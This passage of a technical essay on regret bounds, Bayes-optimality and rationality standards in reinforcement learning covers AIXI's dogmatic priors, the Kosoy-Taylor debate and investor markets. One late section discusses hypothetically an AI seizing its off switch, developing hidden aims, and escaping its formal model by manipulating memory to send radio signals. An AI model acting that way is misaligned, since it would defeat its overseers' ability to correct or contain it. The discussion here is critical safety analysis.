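leaving out logarithms, where $w$ is the number of equations per action. The number $s$ is the sine of an angle between the set of solutions to the equations and the boundary of the set of all probability distributions. If the angle is small, a slight change in the equations can greatly change which distributions they allow. The number κ is a kind of condition number, which measures how strongly errors in the estimates are amplified.

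Appel and Kosoy replace $d^2$ with $d$ in the regret bound, which matches the best possible dependence on $d$ for ordinary linear bandits. For $d=20$, the new bound guarantees any given average regret in about 1/400 as many steps. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or outcomes.

For robust MDPs that restart after every $H$ steps, an action in this framework is a policy for a whole episode, and an outcome is everything that happens during it. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order

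$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

compared with $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ for Tian and colleagues. One factor of $H$ in the older bound is there only because Tian and colleagues let an episode's total reward be as high as $H$, while Appel and Kosoy scale it to about 1. On the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With 10 states and 5 actions, that takes 50 million episodes.

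Unlike Tian and colleagues' algorithm, Appel and Kosoy's doesn't run efficiently. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, with a factor polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. Such an algorithm exists for agents that can see the opponent's actions, but an agent usually can't see which distribution its environment has "chosen".

The two bounds also use different benchmarks. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that Appel and Kosoy's opponent can respond to the agent's current action, while Tian and colleagues' opponent moves at the same time as the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can guarantee breaking even when both players move at once, but is sure to lose if the opponent sees the player's move first and plays well. The faster rate is therefore relative to a weaker benchmark,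 and it does not carry over to Tian and colleagues' problem.

Liu, Luo and colleagues propose a stricter benchmark, the most the agent could guarantee if the opponent were limited at each state to the choices it made there in some episode. If the opponent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the agent must learn to play paper to meet this benchmark, whereas it only has to break even to match the ordinary maximin value. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$ against an opponent that changes its policy $L$ times, but its worst-case regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$.

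The same group has since proved the $\sqrt T$ rate for the worst case. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, achieve regret of order

$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$$

against the stricter benchmark, where $S$ now counts the states at all steps of an episode together. They also explain why the older methods are slower. Those methods estimate the value of each state separately from past visits, and the estimates lag behind when the opponent changes. Suppose a room pays 1 on the first 990,000 visits and nothing on the next 10,000. The average is then still 0.99, so the agent keeps going back. Giving more weight to recent visits shortens the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

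The new algorithm instead keeps a weight for every table whose predicted values lie on a fine grid, and checks whether each table's predictions are consistent with each other over a whole episode. This takes exponential time and memory. For ten steps, two states at each step and a million episodes, there are more than $10^{100}$ tables. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate.

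### A partial law for the square-free sequence

Set-valued hypotheses can rule out some of the contrived policies from the section on wrong models. One such policy plays a bad action as long as the bits match the square-free sequence, which has 1s at square-free positions and 0s elsewhere. *Performance guarantees* shows how a hypothesis that describes only part of this sequence can rule out that policy.

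Suppose the agent earns 0.1 whenever it plays its good action and another 0.9 whenever the bit is 0. If a hypothesis leaves every bit open, an opponent does the most harm to an agent that plays the good action by showing only 1s, which leaves the agent with 0.1 per step. To make the contrived policy play the bad action, the opponent would have to show the square-free sequence, in which about 39.2% of the bits are 0. The agent would then earn 0.353 per step even though it always played badly. Showing only 1s does more harm, so the contrived policy has no regret under this hypothesis.

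Suppose the class also contains a hypothesis that sets every fourth bit and every ninth bit to 0 and leaves the others unspecified. The pattern repeats every 36 positions, so the hypothesis needs only finitely many states. At least a third of the bits are 0, and the good action guarantees 0.4 per step. The opponent does more harm by showing the square-free sequence, which the hypothesis allows, because the contrived policy then earns only 0.353 per step. The policy's regret is therefore at least 0.047 per step, however patient the agent is, so a policy that learns the class can't behave like the contrived one.

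Fixing only every fourth bit would not be enough with these rewards. The guarantee would be 0.325, and the opponent would still do more harm by showing 1s wherever it could. A partial law rules out the mistake only if it covers enough of the good outcomes.

Even with the fuller law, the agent can still make mistakes. In the real square-free environment, it gets 0.353 from the bits alone, so it can reach 0.4 by playing the good action on 47% of steps. If the class includes another law that also fixes every 25th bit, the agent has to play the good action on at least 71% of steps.

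The main hope of the approach, according to *Performance guarantees*, is that a fairly small class of laws might fit in the agent's memory and still explain every likely environment well enough to rule out serious mistakes. Nobody has yet specified such a class, and it is hard to say which environments an agent is likely to meet.

A Bayes-optimal agent with set-valued hypotheses can still fall for a series of false promises. If an opponent could control the bits well enough to spell out a message, it could do more harm by showing bad bits instead. The agent may therefore conclude that some law forces the opponent to send the message. If the only such laws in its prior also force the opponent to keep the promise, the agent will believe the promise.

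### Misfit as a charge on the opponent

Bounds with a penalty for misfit can be written in the same form. For each ordinary hypothesis μ, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* constructs a new hypothesis that, in effect, lets the opponent replace μ with any environment ν but charges it for the distance $d(\mu,\nu)$ between them. In terms of rewards, the value of a policy π under the new hypothesis is

$$\min_\nu\bigl(\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu[U_\gamma]+c\,d(\mu,\nu)\bigr),$$

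where $c$ sets the size of the charge. If the agent has low regret under this hypothesis and the real environment is ν, its reward is at least the maximin value, minus $c\,d(\mu,\nu)$ and a small learning cost. This is a misfit penalty.

Suppose $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between μ and ν in the probability of any event. Since total reward lies between 0 and 1, switching from μ to ν lowers expected total reward by at most $d$. With $c=1$, the opponent therefore gains nothing by switching, so the new hypothesis is equivalent to the old one.

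The advantage of set-valued hypotheses is that they have a Bayesian regret, which an agent with a prior can minimise. Misfit bounds have no obvious equivalent, and Bayes-optimal agents don't appear to satisfy them in general. Policies that minimise the Bayesian regret for set-valued hypotheses learn any learnable countable class under the same condition on the prior as before. If the hypotheses include penalties for misfit, these policies therefore also have a misfit guarantee.

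These hypotheses are slightly more general than plain sets of distributions, because each option open to the opponent comes with a fixed bonus for the agent. The bonus also helps the agent stick to its plans. As Aryal and colleagues explain, when an observation rules out part of what might have happened, the agent adds the reward it expected there to the bonus. This keeps the comparison between policies the same as before the observation. If the agent discarded that reward instead, it could reverse its plan, like the student who put off studying for an exam.

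### When things go better than the worst case

Critics object that an agent that always prepares for the worst case will earn less than it could in more favorable environments. In one experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an agent chooses between two levers. It knows only that the first yields a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulls the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull. If the true probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, it loses an average of 0.3 per pull forever, however often it sees the first lever yield a reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this behavior correct because somebody may be making the first lever look attractive in order to change it later.

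The agent ignores this evidence because it has only one hypothesis. If its class also included the hypothesis that the first lever pays at least 65% of the time, the agent would have to earn nearly 0.65 per pull whenever that hypothesis was true to keep its regret low. The agent's caution depends largely on which favourable hypotheses it considers.

Another experiment shows that caution protects against a badly wrong prior but adds a lot of regret if the world is usually safe. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in a risky world the better lever also sometimes gives a reward of −1000. The cautious agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, its median total regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99% were risky, the two did equally well. The cautious agent had a clear advantage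 only over a Bayesian agent that was 99% sure the world was safe when it was almost certainly risky. In that case, the cautious agent's median regret was 9.6 and the Bayesian agent's was about 610.

A more basic objection is that a regret bound only requires the agent to earn the guaranteed amount. Suppose the only useful thing the bird knows is that the first feeder is empty at most 30% of the time, and in fact it is always full. The bird can stay at home three days out of ten, collect the guaranteed 0.7 a day on average and still have no regret.

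*Performance guarantees* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent has no law about the weather or finding coins, so it expects the worst from both. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If these events are worth more to it than an unburned hand, no hypothesis explains why an opponent would allow them. The bound no longer rules out touching the stove, even though the weather does not affect the stove.

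Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove only to explore, in case that turns out to be useful. Exploration can look foolish and still pay off, as early chemistry experiments did. The post's author answered that this agent had already finished exploring the stove, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that the bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but thought that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. An optimistic algorithm, for example, follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included touching it.

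That defends particular algorithms, not the criterion. Kosoy therefore suggested a stricter criterion to rule out the behaviour, requiring the agent's policy to converge to one that is optimal for the true hypothesis even if the environment contains a little noise. Kosoy soon withdrew this version because several hypotheses can be true at once, and there may be no policy optimal for all of them.

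For example, suppose an agent earns 0.9 when it sees a green light and another 0.1 when it plays action A instead of B. Under complete ignorance, always playing A is the only policy that stays optimal with noise. But a more detailed hypothesis may also be true, in which playing B after a green light causes another green light, so playing B at those times is better. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep touching the stove occasionally, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

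### Laws about average reward

One proposed fix is to give the agent laws about the average reward it gets from the rest of the world. For example, a law might be that the stove always burns and everything else earns the agent at least 0.6 per step on average. With one law for each possible average, the agent would no longer be confused by good luck. It would conclude that the opponent must be fairly generous overall and that touching the stove would still lose reward.

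*Performance guarantees* argues that this fails because the law has to specify the period over which to take the average. A law with a fixed period is easy to write down, for example that at least three of every ten observations are good. But suppose good and bad observations alternate in runs that double in length, like the coin flips in an earlier section. Good observations remain common over the long term, but the runs of bad ones eventually become longer than any fixed period. Every fixed-period law that requires at least one good observation is therefore false, and the agent is left without a law that explains its good luck.

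The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, weighted by its discount factor γ. The law would then change with γ, but learnability requires each hypothesis to stay the same as γ approaches 1. Dropping this requirement would allow a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its effective horizon and then turns everything it touches to gold. To test this law, the agent would have to burn its hand for half that horizon, however patient it was. It would waste much of its life if the law were false, but without the test it would miss the gold if the law were true.

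## Low regret compared with other standards of rational action

Low regret is one of several standards theorists have proposed for judging how an agent acts. The main alternative is Bayes-optimality, which does not guarantee good performance in any particular environment.

### Bayes-optimality with a bad prior

How well a Bayes-optimal agent performs depends on its prior. For prediction, a prior like AIXI's, which gives some weight to every computable environment, generally can't be very bad. The prior depends on the programming language used to measure an environment's simplicity, but switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant and adds at most a constant to the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes.

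Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such protection. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then give this environment a large weight in the prior.

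Suppose the agent is 99% sure of this threat. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.01, so the agent follows the policy for as long as it expects more reward than that from following it. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so its confidence stays at 99% and it never finds out that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

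The prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, and each weight is only about 200 times smaller than before. Since AIXI weights environments by description length, this is like making every description eight bits longer. But with this prior, AIXI can keep pulling any lever that sometimes gives a reward. If the task is to predict bits and the chosen policy gets one in three right, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

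This also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its expected total reward under a prior like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But Leike and Hutter construct another test prior that puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under that prior, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other policies score close to 1. Every computable policy scores close to the maximum possible under some prior.

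The dogmatic prior works because the threatened loss of reward is permanent, which makes it a trap. If disobedience instead removed all reward for only 100 steps, and the agent gave some weight to a world where disobeying brings more reward, a patient enough Bayes-optimal agent would test the threat, just as it tries the risky action in the repeated safe-or-risky choice. In a learnable countable class, the exact prior weights stop mattering in this way as the agent becomes more patient, provided they are all positive. A regret criterion therefore depends less on the exact weights than Bayes-optimality does, but it still depends on which environments are in the class.

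Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that, in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. If one policy does better than a second in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. A short program can produce that history, then give full reward forever if the agent takes the second policy's action and none if it takes the first's, so the first policy does worse in that environment.

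Pareto optimality can fail to rule out poor policies in small classes too. Among the six lever arrangements from the first section, the bird that always pulls the third lever is Pareto optimal, since no other policy does as well when the third lever is the best one. Yet its regret is 0.6 in two of the six arrangements.

### Why a better universal prior may not exist

One response is to look for a natural programming language that would rule out dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter report an attempt to do this by weighting languages by how easily they could simulate each other and finding a stable set of weights, but no such weights exist. One could also require short translations between the chosen language and a reference language, but one would still have to choose the reference language.

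Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that no prior is universal even for prediction. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 considered two conditions one might want a prediction method to meet, that it be computable and that it eventually predict every computable sequence. No method meets both, for much the same reason that every computable policy fails in some computable environment. Given any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence that it never learns, by always choosing a next bit that it gave a probability of at most 1/2.

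A Bayesian mixture over all computable hypotheses meets the first condition but is uncomputable. One might defend it much as Hans Reichenbach defended induction, by arguing that although we can't show that the method always succeeds, it succeeds whenever any method does. The log-loss guarantee from an earlier section implies that the mixture does at most a constant number of bits worse than any computable predictor. However, Sterkenburg points out that if only computable predictors count as usable methods, the mixture isn't one of them.

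Sterkenburg's argument concerns prediction, but it also applies to regret. A hypothesis class, like a prior, is an assumption about the world, and no computable agent can do without one.

Both standards also need somebody to specify the reward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that we can describe any policy as pursuing the goal of following exactly that policy. With that goal as the reward, the policy is Bayes-optimal under every prior and has no regret in any environment.

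### Axioms that allow optimism

Expected utility theory derives Bayes-optimal behaviour from conditions on preferences. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives such a derivation for reinforcement learning, then weakens the conditions to permit more exploration.

In their setting, an agent is about to observe one of several symbols and can accept or reject bets on it. A bet specifies a gain or loss for each symbol. The strict axioms are:

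1. The agent accepts or rejects every bet, and may be willing to do either.
2. It accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the opposite bet, in which all gains and losses change sign.
3. If it accepts two bets, it also accepts any sum of positive multiples of them.
4. It accepts any bet that is sure to gain, and does not reject it.

An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it assigned a single probability to each symbol. It accepts bets with a positive expected gain and rejects those with a negative one. When the bets are whole policies and the symbols are whole histories, the agent is Bayes-optimal.

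The weaker axioms apply to rejection instead. The agent either accepts or rejects each bet. It must accept at least one of a bet and its opposite, and it may accept both. If it rejects two bets, it also rejects their sum, and it rejects sure losses. Such an agent acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted a bet when the expected gain is positive under at least one of them.

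This looks open to exploitation. Suppose the agent's probabilities for heads range from 0.4 to 0.6. One bet gains 1 on heads and loses 1.1 on tails, and a second gains 1 on tails and loses 1.1 on heads. The agent likes each bet because its expected gain is 0.16 under the most favourable probability, but taking both would guarantee a loss of 0.1. Sunehag and Hutter reply that a reinforcement-learning agent takes one action at a time, so nobody can make it take both bets at once. The agent may also learn the outcome only if it accepts a bet, and that information can be worth more than the bet.

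A line of six positions illustrates the difference between a Bayes-optimal agent and an optimistic one. Rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts at one end, where it gets 0.5 per step. The next four positions give nothing, and the far end gives either 1 or nothing. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to both cases and its discount factor is 0.9. Walking to the far end has an expected value of about 0.42, less than the 0.5 from staying, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays at the start forever. An optimistic agent walks because it compares 0.5 with the 0.66 it would get if the far end gave 1.

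At this discount factor, the optimist has a regret of 0.31 if the far end has no reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent has a regret of 0.16 if it has one. The optimist ends up in the right place in both cases, but it gives up more reward by exploring than the knowledge is worth to an agent that discounts this heavily. If γ is above about 0.93, both agents walk to the far end.

Sunehag and Hutter accept this drawback because optimism partly makes up for a planning horizon that is too short. For example, a program may be able to plan only one game ahead even though its designer cares about a thousand games. If it maximises expected reward over one game, it explores too little for the designer's purposes. Sunehag and Hutter consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can optimise a plan for its whole life.

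Even Sunehag and Hutter's weaker rationality axioms exclude some agents whose regret goes to zero. Suppose one option is known to give a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. Some learning algorithms have phases of pure exploration in which they would try the first option because they know less about it, although it can't be better. The axioms forbid this. They do permit choosing an option that gives between 0.2 and 0.85 over the one that gives between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the middle of the wider range is below 0.7. The standard bandit method also violates the axioms, because it sometimes tries levers that already look hopeless, yet it learns every class of bandits.

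Conversely, an agent can satisfy the axioms and still stay at the wrong end of the line. Sunehag and Hutter therefore consider only agents that satisfy the axioms, and among these they look for ones that make few errors. They also suggest that an agent could start pessimistically, by ruling out every action that would be disastrous in some environment it considers possible, and then choose optimistically among the rest. In the example with the two doors, this rules out both doors, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

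### Rational risk

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leave beliefs out altogether. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is deployed. Let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the most reward an agent can expect from step $h$ to the end of an episode if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays perfectly afterwards. The expected rational value risk of a policy π over $H$ steps is

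$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Bigl[\max_a Q^*_h(s_h,a)-Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)\Bigr].$$

Qian and colleagues describe this as a local and immediate view of rationality, since it judges one move at a time. Each term measures how much an action reduces the most reward the agent can still expect to get. But the sum of these losses is exactly the policy's regret over the episode, which is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned, provided that the policies under consideration include the best one. In the two-door problem, opening the wrong door loses all of the agent's future reward at the first step, and later steps add no further loss.

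The new part of their theory compares training with deployment. They define an empirical version of the risk as an average over training episodes, and bound the gap between it and the actual risk. The bound grows with the difference between the training and deployment environments' starting states and transition probabilities, and the transition part grows with the square of the episode's length. Other terms depend on how complex the agent's value functions can be and how many training episodes it had. One term, for how much the policy may have changed during training, does not shrink with more episodes.

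They tested the theory on two small simulated tasks, driving a taxi and walking along a cliff. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but never in deployment. More frequent replacement led to a larger gap. With replacement 10% of the time, a penalty on large network weights reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in the taxi task and from 206.7 to 150.1 in the cliff task. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the taxi results varied a lot between runs.

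However, an agent can have a small gap without acting rationally, since an agent that acts equally badly in training and in deployment has no gap. The bound is useful to somebody who has already measured low risk in training and wants to know whether it will stay low in deployment, which is a narrower question than how to recognise an agent that acts well.

### Kosoy and Taylor on averages and guarantees

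*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three arguments for requiring a guarantee in each environment rather than only on average.

The first is about what learning means. On this account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging to the optimal behaviour for that hypothesis. A regret bound describes this convergence. The dogmatic AIXI shows why one might want this definition, since it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately but never learns a better policy.

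The second argument is that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but only one universe is actual, and it probably isn't among them. The agent's good average therefore doesn't explain why it should do well in the actual universe.

The third is that evolution selected people for tasks like gathering berries and running from lions, but they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds beyond the conditions that produced them.

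Jessica Taylor disputed this in the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 proposal. Taylor's alternative was something like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments. On this view, evolution tries many priors, including plenty of simple ones, so it may well find one that works in our world. That would explain the result without a guarantee for other worlds.

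Kosoy answered that simple priors often lead to "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks raising its left arm might send it to hell will never raise that arm and so will never learn otherwise. Such a belief is a small version of the dogmatic prior. Kosoy argued that if an agent's success depends on its prior happening to lack such beliefs, the theory leaves out part of what intelligence is. Kosoy suspected that rationality includes some optimism and gave the example of scientists who experimented with electricity and magnetism before they knew enough physics to be sure it was safe.

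Taylor's best reply was that the success is no coincidence, because evolution selected the prior. But Taylor conceded that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory can't explain this for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy, on the other side, came to describe the prior that evolution should give us as a compressed account of physics. It would have to be simple enough for evolution to find, give the true environment a high probability, and be at least approximately learnable. By then, the two disagreed mainly about whether learnability belongs in the definition of rationality or is just a fact about good priors.

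The evidence from human evolution is weaker than it first appears. The same physics governs lions and rockets, so a prior that fits the ancestral environment well might also work for engineering without any guarantee across a class of environments. Another participant suggested that intelligence consists of many innovations, each somewhat useful for a fairly broad range of tasks, and compared it to the human body, which can handle many kinds of objects without any simple principle behind it. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core of a spine, jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest mostly adds efficiency. Kosoy argued that if the mind were only a set of tricks for particular ancestral problems, we should be surprised that people reached the moon.

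Taylor also argued that asymptotic guarantees suit limited, repeatable problems but not decisions made only once, such as how to steer a civilisation. For example, an agent that uses posterior sampling and assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial has a 5% chance of starting one each time it draws a hypothesis. Kosoy expected a suitable agent to discard such an unlikely hypothesis and then avoid war. Kosoy also pointed out that the limit is in the discount factor, not in time, so the agent can't ignore early losses.

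That reply protects the agent from reckless sampling, but it does not guarantee low regret. If the 5% hypothesis were true, the cautious agent would never get the benefit, and its regret would stay high in that environment. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs and enough to lose would also avoid war. For a choice that nobody can test or repeat, both standards lead to the same behaviour, which is determined by the prior.

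Kosoy considered giving up regret as a definition of intelligence and using it only to prove that a machine can learn what people know and value. One reason against this was that nearly Bayes-optimal play is hard to compute when the class of environments isn't learnable. Kosoy also sketched a prior that favours environments in which an agent can learn despite some mistakes. Taylor thought this assumed good luck instead of explaining it, like noticing that things keep ending up lower than expected without arriving at a theory of gravity.

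### Comparing the agent with someone less than all-knowing

Regret compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved with full knowledge of its environment. One objection is that this benchmark encourages the agent to seek the best option when a nearly as good one would do. Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option satisficing.

Suppose a bird has a million levers and an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Each lever gives a fixed reward, and the bird thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With Thompson sampling, the bird samples a possible reward for each untried lever, and the highest of these nearly a million samples almost always exceeds the best reward it has actually found. It therefore tries a new lever on almost every step and gets about 0.5 per step. A bird that stops at the first lever giving at least 0.99 needs about 100 pulls to find one.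 Its regret is about 0.01 per step, half from the search and half from settling for less than the best.

The earlier paper on satisficing Thompson sampling turns this idea into a general algorithm, which aims for a near-optimal action that is easier to find than the best one. The standard benchmark does not need to change, because the satisficing bird already does better under discounted regret, which includes the reward lost while searching. The problem lies with algorithms that try to identify the best action however long that takes.

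Other benchmarks limit what the comparison policy knows. For a machine that serves a person, Kosoy suggested comparing the machine with an agent that has all of that person's knowledge, not with one that knows the truth. If the person doesn't know which of two doors is the good one, the benchmark is only 1/2, and the machine has no regret whichever door it opens. If the person does know, the machine has to find out from the person. This standard doesn't require knowledge that nobody had, but it depends on whose knowledge we choose.

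One can also limit the comparison policy's computing power. In the 2018 proposal, Kosoy describes a way to turn any policy into a hypothesis, so that an agent with low regret under the hypothesis does nearly as well as that policy in every environment. A class of such hypotheses would compare the agent with, say, every policy that runs within a certain time. Traps can still make this class unlearnable, since two of the policies may open different doors. The class also can't contain every computable policy if the agent itself is to be computable. Putnam's sequence shows this for prediction, because some other computable predictor gets every bit right and the given predictor never matches it. An agent can therefore meet a limited benchmark most easily if it has more computing power than the policies it is compared with.

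### Getting it right the first time

Abram Demski, an AI researcher who has studied how agents can learn from logic, objected that learners of this kind don't get things right on the first try. A person who has just understood the rules of chess can work out a lot by thinking before playing a game. Demski argued that an agent gets many tries before its first real game by reasoning about hypothetical ones, and that a theory of rationality should account for this.

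Most known regret bounds do reflect learning by trial and error. In the 2018 proposal, Kosoy found it unsatisfactory that they require many times more experience than the environment takes to restart or settle down. An agent with a good model should be able to predict further ahead without waiting to see each cycle. Kosoy hoped for better bounds that use the separation of real environments into scales, which lets people study large objects without knowing about their smallest parts.

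Kosoy, however, rejected the idea of a separate type of learning-theoretic agent. In Kosoy's view, there are only agents that have certain provable properties and agents that don't. If learning theory proves that something is impossible, an agent that reasons logically can't do it either. If thinking ahead helps, an agent that does so should satisfy a better bound.

Kosoy sketched how this might work for an agent connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose a short but slow program correctly describes part of the world. Because the program is short, the agent needs few observations to learn that it fits, but the agent can't run it fast enough to use the answers. A much longer program gives the same answers quickly, but learning it from the world alone would take many observations. The agent can instead use its spare time to learn that the two programs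 agree, and then act on the fast one. The aim would be a bound that counts physical observations and computations separately. Kosoy had not worked out the details.

This answers the objection for chess, where a poor first game does little harm. Before an irreversible choice, the agent can also learn by computing, but computation cannot reveal which of two otherwise identical doors is the good one.

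### What a bound leaves unsettled

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a regret bound would settle how a capable agent behaves. One could use a bound to argue that a machine won't take control of its own off switch, because doing so would score badly and the machine provably scores well. Byrnes finds this argument suspiciously easy, since ordinary regret proofs don't cover off switches or hidden goals. He suspects that the hard part of the problem still has to be solved elsewhere.

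Byrnes thinks that proving a regret bound may require solving the problem of keeping a system's aims in line with its objective. A system that updates a list of hypotheses by Bayes' rule has no aims within that calculation. But Byrnes believes that to invent new concepts as people do, a system has to search for useful thoughts and be rewarded for finding them. That search could develop aims of its own. If so, nobody could prove a regret bound for the system without first showing that its aims stay in line with its objective, and the bound could only be the last step of a safety argument.

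Kosoy holds that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that goes to zero under some natural prior. Kosoy believes this is true of the neural networks people already train, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. The claim needs an independent account of which priors count as natural, because Leike and Hutter proved that every computable policy, including "do nothing", is almost Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

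A true regret bound can also leave much of an agent's conduct unconstrained. If regret is at most 0.001 at an effective horizon of a million steps, the agent can give up the equivalent of 1,000 steps of full reward in any way. Whether this is harmless depends on whether the reward reflects every harm the agent could do. The theorem also covers only the actions in the formal model. Byrnes mentions a program that manipulates its memory to send radio signals, which would affect the world through a channel outside the model. Kosoy has suggested running such a program in encrypted form so that it can't exploit the hardware, but the known methods slow computation enormously.

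### Low regret and world models

Richens and co-authors proved in 2025 that low regret on enough different goals does reveal something about an agent's knowledge. They consider an agent that receives a goal made up of up to $n$ successive parts, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. From the policy alone, one can then reconstruct an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

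$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$, δ = 0.1 and $n=201$, the error is at most about 0.05.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a door opens it. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in a long series of pushes, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. A capable agent chooses the more likely one, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches, divided by the number of pushes, is close to the true probability.

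The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many visible states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It fails for agents that are good only at immediate goals, because their policies need not determine these probabilities. Low regret for a single reward isn't enough either. A bird that always pulls the best of three levers has no regret, but its behaviour doesn't reveal how often the other two give a reward. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed to build a model of the environment, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts.

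### Investors with right and wrong models

*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies what happens when agents built to different standards compete. In each period of the market, one of several states occurs, with probabilities that don't change over time. Each state has one asset, which pays out only if that state occurs. Every investor divides all their wealth among the assets and tries to maximise its growth rate. Prices adjust so that demand equals supply.

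Regret here is the total shortfall in the logarithm of wealth, compared with the best fixed division in hindsight. When two investors' wealths are divided by each other, prices cancel out. If $w_T$ is wealth after $T$ periods and A and B start with equal amounts,

$$\ln\frac{w_T(\mathrm{A})}{w_T(\mathrm{B})}=\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mathrm{B})-\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mathrm{A}).$$

An investor survives if their share of total wealth doesn't go to zero. By the equation, this requires their regret to stay within a constant of every competitor's.

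A Bayesian investor with a finite list of models that includes the true one has constant expected regret. With two equally weighted models, this investor always has at least half the wealth of someone who started with the same amount and knew the true probabilities. Standard no-regret algorithms assume nothing about how the states arise, and their regret grows like $\ln T$. That is very low by the standards of earlier sections, but not low enough for an investor using them to survive against the Bayesian.

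Suppose that, with two assets, a no-regret learner falls short of an investor who knows the probabilities by $\tfrac12\ln T$ in log wealth. After a million periods, its average shortfall is about seven millionths per period, but it has only a thousandth of the informed investor's wealth, and its share keeps shrinking. Even if two learners both have regret proportional to $\ln T$, the wealth share of the one with the larger constant almost surely goes to zero.

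The result reverses if all the Bayesian's models are slightly wrong. Suppose the first state has a probability of 0.6 and the closest model assigns it 0.59. The Bayesian then loses about 0.0002 per period but stays ahead of the no-regret learner for roughly 24,000 periods. After 100,000 periods, the no-regret learner is about three million times richer. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian without the true model vanishes against any no-regret learner, however small the error.

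A Bayesian with the right models can also fail. If it makes small random mistakes in weighting new data, its beliefs never settle, even if the mistakes average out to zero. Any competitor whose beliefs converge to the truth then drives it out of the market.

The successful Bayesian does better because of what it knows in advance, not because it uses Bayes' rule. A Bayesian that starts with a continuous range of models has regret of order $\ln T$, like the no-regret learner. Taylor argues that selection can supply a good prior. In this market, selection does favour an investor who starts with a short list of models that includes the right one, but if every such list is even slightly wrong, it favours the investors with low regret.
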